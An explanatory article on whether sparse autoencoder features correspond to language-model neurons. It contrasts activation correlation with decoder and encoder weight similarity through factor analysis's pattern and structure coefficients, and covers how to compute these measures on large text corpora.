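# Correlation and weight similarity as measures of how dictionary features relate to neurons

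## Features, neurons, loadings and correlations

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a combination of learned units called features. A good feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script. People who study a feature often ask whether it corresponds to one of the larger network's own units, its neurons. They usually either correlate the feature's activation with each neuron's over a large body of text, or find the neuron on which the feature has the largest weight in the autoencoder. The two methods can identify different neurons. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found the highest correlation with neuron 67 and the highest weight on neuron 227.

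Statisticians used the same two quantities much earlier in factor analysis, a method for explaining many test scores by a few underlying abilities. They call the correlations structure coefficients and the weights pattern coefficients. A short formula relates the two and shows when they agree.

### Neurons and learned features

A transformer, the design behind current language models, carries a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original width. A neuron is one hidden unit between the two matrices, and its activation is its value after the nonlinear function.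 In a layer with 512 neurons, the activations on one token form a point in a 512-dimensional space, and each neuron is one axis of that space.

The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron's axis separately, so these axes have a role in the computation that other directions lack. Researchers call them a privileged basis. The MLP's output, after the final matrix, has no such axes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that would reproduce how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when the units were MLP activations than when they were coordinates of the MLP output. Many published autoencoders are trained on MLP outputs or on the residual stream (the running vector that passes between layers), so their weights don't refer to neurons.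 What follows concerns autoencoders trained on MLP activations.

Bricken and colleagues did this for a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. They used 8 billion activation vectors and trained dictionaries (another name for sparse autoencoders) of between 512 and 131,072 features, then studied one with 4,096 features most closely. A dictionary approximates the vector of neuron activations $\mathbf{x}$ as

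$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is that feature's direction, a list of 512 numbers scaled to have length one. Each number in the list is a decoder weight. If feature $i$ has a decoder weight of 0.3 on some neuron, then every extra unit of the feature's activation adds 0.3 to the reconstructed activation of that neuron.

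The feature activations come from the other half of the autoencoder, the encoder:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_e$ contains the encoder weights of feature $i$, one per neuron, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ shifts the point at which each feature switches on. A feature therefore has two sets of weights, encoder and decoder, which need not be equal. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), earlier work mostly identified a feature with its decoder weights alone. The paper instead treats the two sets as a pair, in which the encoder weights determine when the feature is active and the decoder weights determine what it adds when it is.

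Training adjusts all of these numbers to keep both the squared error of the reconstruction and the total activation of the features small. The penalty on total activation keeps most features at zero on any given token. It also makes the problem solvable, since 512 numbers can be written as a sum over 4,096 directions in endless ways, only a few of which use a handful of directions. Neither quantity penalises features for rising and falling together, which matters for the later discussion of factor analysis.

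Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in this small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One of the researchers scored neurons and features on how well a single description fitted them, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature sample scored 12. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature its own combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, but the overlaps do little harm because few features are present at a time. If this explanation is right, 512 units are too few to list all the features, which is the reason for having eight times as many features as neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives other possible causes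 of polysemantic neurons. For example, features may be at right angles to one another, and so not in superposition, but lie along directions that aren't neuron axes.

Recent work has challenged the hypothesis. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition, which came from image models. Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable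 Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one large model to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, is less optimistic. Across 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons on each token, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

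These results leave open how many features a model has, but they make it more likely that many learned features simply duplicate neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found such duplication in transcoders, which are dictionaries closely related to sparse autoencoders that predict an MLP's output from its input. In the late layers of the models they examined, features that closely matched a single neuron were a minority of the dictionary but often accounted for about half of all feature activations, and in some models well over half.

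### What it means to ask for a match

If a feature that tracks some worrying behaviour is, for all purposes, a neuron, an auditor (someone who examines a model for hidden or dangerous behaviour) can set the dictionary aside and watch the neuron. The neuron is part of the model, so watching it involves no approximation. By contrast, when Bricken and colleagues substituted the dictionary's reconstruction for the real activations, they lost 21% of what the MLP layer contributed to prediction. Single neurons can be useful in this role. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without any training and used them to flag harmful text. The neurons mostly did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had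 undergone further training.

If instead no neuron matches the feature, a search through neurons one at a time could miss the behaviour, so the dictionary is useful. Bricken and colleagues checked their showcase features against neurons to make sure that dictionary learning had not merely given them "a particularly nice neuron".

The transcoder features that Shabalin and Piotrowski matched to neurons tended to reappear when training started from a different random seed, while the other features varied more. A match is therefore some evidence that a feature reflects the model rather than an accident of training the dictionary. This may not hold for sparse autoencoders, because they learn different things from transcoders.

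All of these uses depend on what counts as a match. The activation correlation between feature $i$ and neuron $j$ is the ordinary Pearson correlation of their activations over many tokens,

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(f_i, x_j)}{\mathrm{sd}(f_i)\,\mathrm{sd}(x_j)}$$

and it runs from −1 to 1. Bricken and colleagues computed it over about 40 million tokens. Its value depends on the text as well as on the network: change the mixture of languages in the dataset, and the correlation changes too, with every weight where it was.

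The decoder weight is a fixed number in the trained dictionary, so it can be read without running any text through the model. Because each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length one, the weight on neuron $j$ is also the cosine of the angle between the feature's direction and that neuron's axis. A weight of 1 would mean that the feature points along the axis and adds to no other neuron. "Weight similarity" or "cosine similarity" between a feature and a neuron usually means this quantity or its encoder counterpart. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a transcoder feature as a match when its encoder and decoder each have a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding weights of the same neuron, and then they check that the activations agree.

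The correlation between a feature and a neuron describes how their activations vary together over a dataset, whatever the reason, while a decoder weight describes what the feature adds to the neuron when every other feature keeps its value. Both seem like reasonable measures of how the two are related, but factor analysts have long had to distinguish them.

### The factor model

Factor analysis starts from a set of observed variables that someone has measured on many people. A teaching seminar from UCLA uses eight questionnaire items about anxiety over the statistics program SPSS, among them "Statistics makes me cry" and "All computers hate me". Answers to the items correlate with one another. The analyst supposes that they do so because a smaller number of unobserved quantities, the factors, lie behind them. As Wu (2008) sets it out in a doctoral thesis on the interpretation of such models,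 the model is a regression of every variable on the same factors:

$$y_j = p_{j1}F_1 + p_{j2}F_2 + \cdots + p_{jm}F_m + u_j$$

Here $y_j$ is variable $j$, and $F_1$ to $F_m$ are the factors. The variables and factors are all standardised to have mean zero and variance one. The $p_{jk}$ are weights, and $u_j$ is the part of variable $j$ that the factors leave unexplained, which is assumed to be uncorrelated with every factor. Unlike the explanatory variables in an ordinary regression, the factors are not part of the data, so the analyst has to infer them from the correlations among the $y$'s. When this model is applied to a dictionary, the neurons are the observed variables and the features are the factors.

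An analyst can rotate the factors, replacing them with new combinations of themselves, and the model will fit exactly as well as before, so the data do not determine which factors to use. Analysts usually aim for a table in which each variable has large weights on as few factors as possible. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, and an oblique rotation lets them correlate. Wu thinks oblique rotation is usually more realistic, at least in psychology, where reading ability and mathematical ability, for example, are distinct but correlated. A trained dictionary is like the oblique case because its training objective does not require its features to be uncorrelated.

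Oblique factors are described by three matrices. The pattern matrix $P$ contains the weights $p_{jk}$, with a row for each variable and a column for each factor. Each weight is the change in variable $j$, in standard deviations, when factor $k$ rises by one standard deviation and the other factors are held constant. The structure matrix $S$ has the same shape, but its entries $s_{jk}$ are the correlations between variables and factors, with nothing held constant. The factor correlation matrix $\Phi$ contains the correlations $\phi_{lk}$ between factors $l$ and $k$.

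It takes two lines to get from one to the other. Multiply both sides of the regression by $F_k$ and average over all the people in the sample. The left side becomes the correlation $s_{jk}$, since both quantities have mean zero and variance one. On the right, the average of each product $F_l F_k$ is $\phi_{lk}$, and the remainder drops out because it does not correlate with the factors. This leaves

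$$s_{jk} = \sum_l p_{jl}\,\phi_{lk}, \qquad\text{or for the whole table}\qquad S = P\Phi$$

The sum is easier to read after splitting off the term for factor $k$ itself:

$$s_{jk} = p_{jk} + \sum_{l \neq k} p_{jl}\,\phi_{lk}$$

The correlation between a variable and factor $k$ is thus the variable's weight on that factor plus an indirect part that comes through the other factors. The indirect part is large when the variable depends heavily on another factor that is closely correlated with factor $k$.

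When the factors are uncorrelated, every $\phi_{lk}$ with $l \neq k$ is zero, so the indirect part vanishes and $S$ equals $P$. Using the single word "loading" for the entries of both matrices is harmless in that case, but the usage has continued where factors are correlated. UCLA's seminar interprets loadings as correlations in its part on principal components, a related method whose components are uncorrelated. For oblique factors, the course slides *EFA II* reserve the word for the pattern matrix and warn that the entries of the structure matrix are "not equivalent to loadings".

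Textbooks have also disagreed on which table to interpret. Wu surveyed 40 books and articles on factor analysis published between 1940 and 2007. Twelve used the pattern matrix alone, one used the structure matrix alone, and sixteen used both. Five worked with uncorrelated factors, where the choice does not arise, and six did not indicate which they used.

### A variable that correlates with a factor it does not depend on

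Take two standardised factors with a correlation of 0.6, and a variable with weights (0.7, 0). It depends on Factor 1 and does not depend on Factor 2 at all. The formula gives its correlations with the two factors:

$$(0.7,\ 0)\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix} = (0.7 \times 1 + 0 \times 0.6,\ \ 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 1) = (0.70,\ 0.42)$$

The variable correlates 0.42 with Factor 2, even though Factor 2 contributes nothing to it. The correlation arises entirely because Factor 1, which raises the variable, tends to be high when Factor 2 is high. Raising Factor 2 while holding Factor 1 fixed would not change the variable. But an analyst who looked only at correlations and followed the common rule of thumb that anything above 0.4 is worth interpreting would list the variable under both factors.

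Knowing the correlation between the factors is enough to correct the error. Multiplying the correlations by the inverse of $\Phi$ recovers the weights, $P = S\Phi^{-1}$. For two factors, this means subtracting from each correlation the part due to the other factor, then rescaling. For Factor 2 the subtraction gives 0.42 − 0.6 × 0.70 = 0, so its weight is zero. The correlations 0.70 and 0.42 alone are not enough to establish this, because if the factors were uncorrelated, the same two values would mean that the variable depends on both.

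The same pattern appears in real data from UCLA's questionnaire, where the two factors correlate at 0.636. The item "All computers hate me" has weights of −0.017 on Factor 1 and 0.933 on Factor 2, so it depends almost entirely on Factor 2, yet it correlates at 0.577 with Factor 1. Across the eight items, ten correlations but only seven weights exceed 0.4 in absolute value, so the factors appear related to more of the items when measured by correlation than by weight.

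Squared correlations also count the same variance more than once. With uncorrelated factors, the squared loadings of a variable add up to the share of its variance that the factors explain. For the variable with weights (0.7, 0), that share is 0.49, but its squared correlations add up to 0.67. Wu gives an example from a well-known set of 24 ability tests given to schoolchildren. Four factors explain 46% of the total variance of the tests, but the squared correlations add up to 76%. For four of the tests, the sum is more than 100%, which is impossible for a share of variance.

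A correlation can overestimate or underestimate the separate association between a factor and a variable, although Wu concludes that it always overestimates it. Wu's conclusion holds in the examples so far, where the indirect part has the same sign as the weight or the weight is close to zero. "Statistics makes me cry" has weights of 0.740 on Factor 1 and −0.137 on Factor 2. Its correlation with Factor 1 is 0.740 − 0.137 × 0.636, or 0.653, which is smaller than the weight. Its correlation with Factor 2 is 0.333, which has the opposite sign from the weight. This is an example of what statisticians call suppression.

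## Reading a trained dictionary as a factor model

In a dictionary, a feature's correlation with a neuron depends mostly on the decoder weights and the correlations among features, much as a factor's correlation with a variable in factor analysis depends on the pattern coefficients and the correlations among factors. The rest comes from the reconstruction error, which can still be correlated with the features after training.

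### From decoder weights to correlations

Adding the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e}$ turns the dictionary's approximation into an exact equation:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + D\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{e}$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, so $D_{kj}$ is the decoder weight of feature $j$ on neuron $k$. For neuron $k$ alone, the equation is

$$x_k = b_k + \sum_j D_{kj} f_j + e_k$$

Now take the covariance of both sides with the activation of one feature, $f_i$. The constant $b_k$ drops out, and the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances:

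$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_k, f_i) = \sum_j D_{kj}\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_j, f_i) + \mathrm{Cov}(e_k, f_i)$$

Dividing by the standard deviations $\sigma(x_k)$ and $\sigma(f_i)$ turns the left side into the activation correlation $s_{ki}$. On the right, $\mathrm{Cov}(f_j, f_i)$ is the correlation $\phi_{ji}$ times both features' standard deviations, so $\sigma(f_i)$ cancels and $\sigma(f_j)$ stays:

$$s_{ki} = \sum_j \frac{D_{kj}\,\sigma(f_j)}{\sigma(x_k)}\,\phi_{ji} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e_k, f_i)}{\sigma(x_k)\,\sigma(f_i)}$$

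The fraction inside the sum is the standardised weight $P_{kj}$, the dictionary's version of a pattern coefficient. With $R$ for the table of residual terms, the whole result is

$$S = P\Phi + R$$

This holds exactly for any dictionary, well trained or not, as long as all four tables come from the same text and every neuron and feature in them varies.

Standardising can reverse the order of two weights. Suppose a neuron has a standard deviation of 1, feature A has a decoder weight of 0.5 on it and a standard deviation of 0.8, and feature B has a weight of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standardised weights are 0.40 for A and 0.18 for B. If the two features correlate at 0.5, no other feature contributes and the residual is uncorrelated with both, then A correlates with the neuron at 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.49, and B at 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.38, more than half of which comes through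 A.

Rare features have small standard deviations. A feature that is 1 on one token in 10,000 and zero otherwise has a standard deviation of about 0.01. Even with a decoder weight of 1, its standardised weight on a neuron with a standard deviation of 0.1 is only 0.1, because most of the neuron's variance comes from tokens where the feature is zero.

Standardised weights also don't depend on the units of a feature's activation. Doubling the activation on every token and halving the decoder weights changes neither the reconstruction nor $P$. This helps when a dictionary's decoder columns differ in length. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023) describes one such dictionary, trained to replicate the work of Bricken and colleagues. Its columns differed in length because a bug kept the training code from resetting them to length one.

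### The decoder as a regression

Whether $R$ is small depends on how training sets the decoder. Suppose first that the feature activations on every token are fixed, and that training can choose $D$ and $\mathbf{b}$ freely. The squared error is a sum over neurons,

$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(x_k - b_k - \sum_j D_{kj} f_j\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. Row $k$ of $D$ occurs only in the term for neuron $k$, so a layer of 512 neurons gives 512 separate problems. Each is an ordinary least-squares regression of one neuron on all the features.

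At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $b_k$ is zero, so the average error $\mathbb{E}[e_k]$ is zero. The derivative with respect to $D_{ki}$ is also zero, so $\mathbb{E}[e_k f_i] = 0$. Therefore $\mathrm{Cov}(e_k, f_i)$ is zero for every neuron and feature. It follows that $R$ is zero, $S = P\Phi$ holds as in factor analysis, and the decoder weights are partial regression coefficients.

Actual training is more constrained. Bricken and colleagues keep every decoder column at length one. Otherwise training could evade the penalty on total activation (the L1 penalty) by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column to match. Under this constraint a column can turn but can't stretch, so only the part of the gradient at right angles to $\mathbf{d}_i$ has to be zero. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $\mathbf{d}_i$ is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[f_i\mathbf{e}]$, and therefore

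$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{e}, f_i) = \mu_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

for some number $\mu_i$. The average error is still zero here. Although the same bias $\mathbf{b}$ also enters the encoder in this design, the encoder has a second bias that can absorb any change. The leftover covariance is spread over the neurons in the same proportions as the feature's own direction, and a neuron on which the feature has no decoder weight gets none of it.

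The L1 penalty determines the size of $\mu_i$. Let the loss be the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the total activation. Multiplying feature $i$'s encoder weights and encoder bias by a number slightly above 1 multiplies its activation by the same number on every token. At the optimum no such rescaling lowers the loss, which requires $2\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbb{E}[f_i\mathbf{e}] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f_i]$. Since $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length one, $\mu_i = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f_i]/2$. This is positive because the penalty makes activations too small, an effect known as shrinkage, and the missing part of each feature's contribution ends up in the error. In the formula for the correlation, the residual then combines with the feature's own weight:

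$$s_{ki} = (1 + c_i)\,P_{ki} + \sum_{j\neq i} P_{kj}\,\phi_{ji}, \qquad c_i = \frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f_i]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}$$

If a rare feature always has the same strength and appears alone, the penalty lowers its activation by $\lambda/2$. When this reduction is a tenth of the true value, $c_i$ is about 0.11, so the direct part of the correlation is about 11% larger than the standardised weight. This percentage is the same for every neuron, so it does not change which neuron has the feature's largest weight.

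Some dictionaries let their columns take any length and multiply each activation by the length of its column in the penalty, as in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). These dictionaries have the same residual, because only the product of activation and length affects the loss. Dictionaries that limit the number of active features without penalizing the size of their activations don't have this kind of shrinkage.

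This applies to a dictionary at its optimum, on text like its training data. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and covariances differ on other text, so it is better to compute $R$ than to assume it is negligible. A small $R$ does not guarantee that the decoder weights are sound, because least squares will fit even badly chosen features.

### Encoder weights as filters

Factor analysts estimate each person's factors with a weighted sum of the person's answers. The weights are a third set of coefficients, called factor score coefficients. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/patternMatrix* describes each one as an item's unique contribution to determining the factor, adjusted for all the other items. A dictionary's encoder estimates features from neuron activations in much the same way.

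Scoring weights can be large where both the pattern coefficient and the correlation are zero. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain how this happens in brain research, where classifiers infer a person's mental state from many electrodes or scanner voxels. Researchers often assumed that the brain processes that state at the channels with the largest classifier weights. Haufe and colleagues call these weights a filter because they extract a signal from the channels, while a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. They warn that a surgeon who used a filter to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

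Their simplest example has two channels. One contains a signal $s$ and an unrelated disturbance $n$, such as a heartbeat, and the other contains only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best filter is $(1, -1)$. The second channel is uncorrelated with $s$, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first channel's because subtracting it cancels $n$.

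A filter can be converted into a pattern. If the columns of $W$ are filters, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels, and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance matrix of the extracted signals, the patterns are the columns of

$$A = \Sigma_x\, W\, \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

With $s$ and $n$ uncorrelated and each of variance 1, the example gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

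so the pattern correctly places the signal in the first channel only. The formula is $P = S\Phi^{-1}$ in other notation. The product $\Sigma_x W$ is the covariance between the channels and the extracted signals, and multiplying by $\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$ removes what each signal shares with the others. As Haufe and colleagues point out, a least-squares regression of the channels on the extracted signals has exactly the same solution, so a pattern is what a decoder estimates.

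Filter weights are proportional to the pattern if the signals are uncorrelated with one another and so are the channels, which Haufe and colleagues say rarely happens in brain data. Forcing the filter to be sparse doesn't make its weights match the pattern, because a filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal that appears in many channels.

They also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and a known true pattern. The classifiers' own weights correlated with that pattern at between 0.44 and 0.76, and the converted weights at 0.96 or more. Correlating each channel separately with the class label gave 0.87. A strong disturbance in one corner of the simulated grid inflated the channels' variance, which lowered their correlations with the label even though the signal was as strong there as elsewhere. Covariances, which are not divided by a channel's standard deviation, recovered the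 pattern about as well as the converted weights did. Similarly, a neuron can have a low correlation with a feature because other inputs add to the neuron's variance.

The conversion formula assumes linear filters and no more signals than channels. A dictionary with 4,096 features on 512 neurons and a ReLU in its encoder satisfies neither condition. For nonlinear models, Haufe and colleagues suggest fitting the pattern by regression instead, which a dictionary's training has already done. An auditor can therefore use the decoder to see how a feature appears in the neurons. The encoder weights show which neurons the feature's activation depends on, including those that only cancel interference.

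In practice, a feature's encoder and decoder weights differ considerably. Nanda trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on a one-layer model with 2,048 neurons and compared the two sets of weights for each feature. Excluding features that almost never fired, the median cosine was 0.5, with a second cluster near 0.75. Nanda's explanation is that every feature has a "representation" direction, which it adds when present, and a "detection" direction, which is the best one to project onto to measure it. The two would coincide if all the representation directions were at right angles to each other, but there are too many features for that. In the two-channel example, the pattern $(1, 0)$ and the filter $(1, -1)$ have a cosine of only 0.71 even though the filter extracts the signal without error, so a moderate cosine is not a sign of bad training.

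Bricken and colleagues saw this adjustment in three features that respond to different kinds of base64 strings, a way of writing data as text. The features' decoder directions are similar, but their encoder directions are further apart, which keeps one kind of string from activating the feature for another. How closely a feature's encoder and decoder directions align varies between dictionaries. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* reports an average encoder–decoder cosine of about 0.8 for dictionaries trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and substantially lower values for Llama 3.1 8B.

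Rare features give the most extreme cases. About 60% of the features in Nanda's dictionary were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction, but their decoder directions were scattered. Matching them to neurons by encoder weight, unlike matching by decoder weight, would tend to give the same few neurons repeatedly. By contrast, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes features whose decoder directions are correct but whose encoder outputs are almost never large enough for them to be selected as active. The raw decoder weight of such a feature suggests a good match, but its standardised weight is close to zero because the feature's activation hardly varies.

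### Neuron output vectors and feature directions

Dictionaries trained on an MLP's output or on the residual stream have no decoder weights on neurons, but each neuron still has a direction in that space. It is the neuron's column in the MLP's second matrix, called its output vector, and it is what one unit of the neuron's activation adds to the residual stream. For these dictionaries "weight similarity" means the cosine between the output vector $\mathbf{o}_k$ of neuron $k$ and the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of feature $i$:

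$$\cos(\mathbf{o}_k, \mathbf{d}_i) = \frac{\mathbf{o}_k\cdot\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{o}_k\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert}$$

A high value means that the neuron and the feature push later computation in the same direction. It is not a pattern coefficient. The decoder here is a regression of the output coordinates on the features, so it doesn't provide the weights needed to split a neuron's correlation into direct and indirect parts using $S = P\Phi$. Getting those weights would require a separate regression of the neuron activations on the feature activations.

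The geometry also differs. Neuron axes are at right angles to one another, so the squared decoder weights of a unit-length feature add up to one, and a weight of 0.9 on one neuron leaves at most 0.44 for any other. Output vectors have no such limit. The 2,048 neurons in Nanda's model write into a space of 512 dimensions, where their vectors must overlap, so one feature can have a high cosine with several of them. This also means that at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the MLP's output. A dictionary trained on the activations uses some of its decoder weights to describe differences that never reach the rest of the model. Nanda suggested training on the MLP output for this reason, but doing so loses the direct relation between decoder weights and neurons.

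Transcoder features can be compared with neurons by both input and output weights, because a transcoder's encoder reads the MLP's input, as neurons do. The models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two projections of the input, one of them first passed through a nonlinear function, so the neuron's input direction is not obvious. They show that when the activation is large, the neuron responds roughly to a single direction, which is the sum of its two input weight vectors if the activation is positive and their difference if it is negative. They therefore treat each neuron as two units with opposite output vectors. Requiring a feature's encoder and decoder to match the same unit excludes features that write what a neuron writes but respond to something else. The cosine threshold that best separates matched features from the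 rest ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 across their transcoders, so a threshold chosen for one may not suit another.

How well these directions recover real neurons depends on the kind of dictionary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of the output vectors of a few active neurons, so the correct directions are known. It compares a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs with a transcoder trained on the mapping from inputs to outputs. The average cosine between each true output vector and the nearest learned direction was 52.6% higher for the transcoder. So if an autoencoder trained only on outputs has no feature near a neuron's output vector, it may have failed to recover that neuron.

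### Where dictionaries depart from factor analysis

Factor analysts usually assume more than the derivation above needs. *Structure Learning of Latent Factors via Clique Search on Correlation Thresholded Graphs* (2022) makes three typical assumptions: fewer factors than variables, normally distributed factors and independent errors. A dictionary violates all three. The identity $S = P\Phi + R$ still holds, but some of what factor analysts do with it becomes harder.

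With 512 neurons there are 131,328 distinct variances and covariances, but a decoder for 4,096 features has about 2.1 million weights, so covariances alone can't determine the decoder. Training also has to rely on the sparsity of the features on individual tokens. Sparsity removes most of the freedom to rotate factors, since mixing the features would make their activations dense and often negative. Recovering $P$ from $S$ requires $\Phi$ to have an inverse. If the features were linear functions of the neurons, $\Phi$ for 4,096 features would have a rank of at most 512, and infinitely many choices of $P$ would give the same $S$. The ReLU makes an inverse possible, but near-duplicate features can still leave the weights poorly determined.

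Because activations are never negative and mostly zero, correlations between features can be strongly positive but only weakly negative. Two on–off features that are each active on 1% of tokens correlate at 1 if they always occur together, but at only −0.01 if they never do. Large indirect correlations between rare features and neurons therefore come mostly from features that occur together. Sparse features can also be uncorrelated without being independent, which is impossible for factors with a joint normal distribution. "Holding the other features constant" may also describe something that never happens in text, such as a feature for a French word becoming active while the feature for French stays off.

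A factor model also assumes independent errors, which means that the factors account for everything the variables share. A dictionary's errors may not be independent, because if the dictionary lacks a feature that the network uses, that feature's effect remains in the errors of many neurons. This effect may not appear in $R$, which contains only the errors' correlations with features in the dictionary.

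A dictionary's features have an advantage over factors because their activations are exact functions of the neurons, so anyone with the dictionary can compute them and their correlations directly. In factor analysis the data don't fix the factor scores, and *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) gives a procedure for constructing scores that meet every requirement of the model. But computing features from neurons that have already fired reverses the order of cause and effect, since factor analysts usually think of factors as causes of the answers. A decoder weight therefore describes the reconstruction, and changing a feature affects the network's own computation only if someone writes the change back into its activations.

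## Computing the measures for a feature and a neuron

Standardised weights and correlations require activations, unlike raw decoder weights, but one pass over a body of text is enough to compute both. Interpreting the results is harder, because a neuron's scale, a feature's rarity, and the sign and size of the activations can all change which neuron appears to match the feature.

### One pass over the text

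The first step is to choose the text, usually text like the dictionary's training data. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used 100 million tokens to correlate neurons across copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) recorded neuron activations on about 20 million tokens from a random sample of 45,734 documents, each cut off after 1,024 tokens. As is common, each document began with an artificial marker, so about 0.2% of the tokens are markers. It is best to leave these out of a correlation, because many neurons respond to them (Gurnee and colleagues counted 105), and a feature and a neuron could correlate just because both respond to the marker.

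General text may contain few examples of what an auditor is looking for. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests also trying interpretability methods on unusual material, such as gibberish, system prompts, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Correlations on such material should stay separate from those on ordinary text, because pooling the two would make each feature's frequency depend on how much of each kind the analyst included.

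The analyst then runs the text through the model and the dictionary's encoder in batches. Storing all the feature activations would take a lot of space: for 40 million tokens and 4,096 features, about 650 GB. But a correlation needs only the number of tokens $n$ and five running totals, which are $\sum f_i$, $\sum f_i^2$, $\sum x_k$, $\sum x_k^2$ and $\sum f_i x_k$ for feature $i$ and neuron $k$. At the end,

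$$s_{ki} = \frac{n\sum f_i x_k - \sum f_i \sum x_k}{\sqrt{\big(n\sum f_i^2 - (\sum f_i)^2\big)\big(n\sum x_k^2 - (\sum x_k)^2\big)}}$$

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) uses the same totals to find features that correlate with a model's success at a task. The memory needed for the totals doesn't grow with the amount of data. The totals also give both standard deviations, which are used to standardise the weights.

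The totals should be 64-bit floating-point numbers. If every token adds 1 to a 32-bit total, the total stops growing at about 16.8 million because the format can't represent the next integer. The formula also subtracts large numbers that may be nearly equal, which loses precision, so for neurons whose average is far from zero it helps to subtract a rough average from every activation first.

Computing the measures for a single feature and 512 neurons takes very little compute. A full table for 4,096 features has 2.1 million entries, and one for 131,072 features has 67 million, which take up about half a gigabyte. The feature correlation matrix needs more memory because it grows with the square of the dictionary's size, from about 130 MB for 4,096 features to 137 GB for 131,072. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, faced a similar problem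 of scale when they compared about 6 billion pairs of features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small. Sparsity reduces the computing time but not the size of the matrix. If 50 features are active on a token, only 2,500 of the products between features are nonzero. An analyst who wants to split one feature's correlations into direct and indirect parts needs only that feature's row of the matrix.

The result should be a list of candidate neurons with the raw weight, standardised weight and correlation of each, along with the number of tokens on which the feature was active. The list should include the top neurons by each measure, because a neuron that ranks high on one may rank low on another.

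### Sampling error and chance

A feature active on one token in a million will be active about ten times in 10 million tokens. Balcells and colleagues warn that a correlation between two features may be spurious when fewer than about ten tokens activate both. They found that using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million made a negligible difference to their tables overall, so the problem mostly affects rare features.

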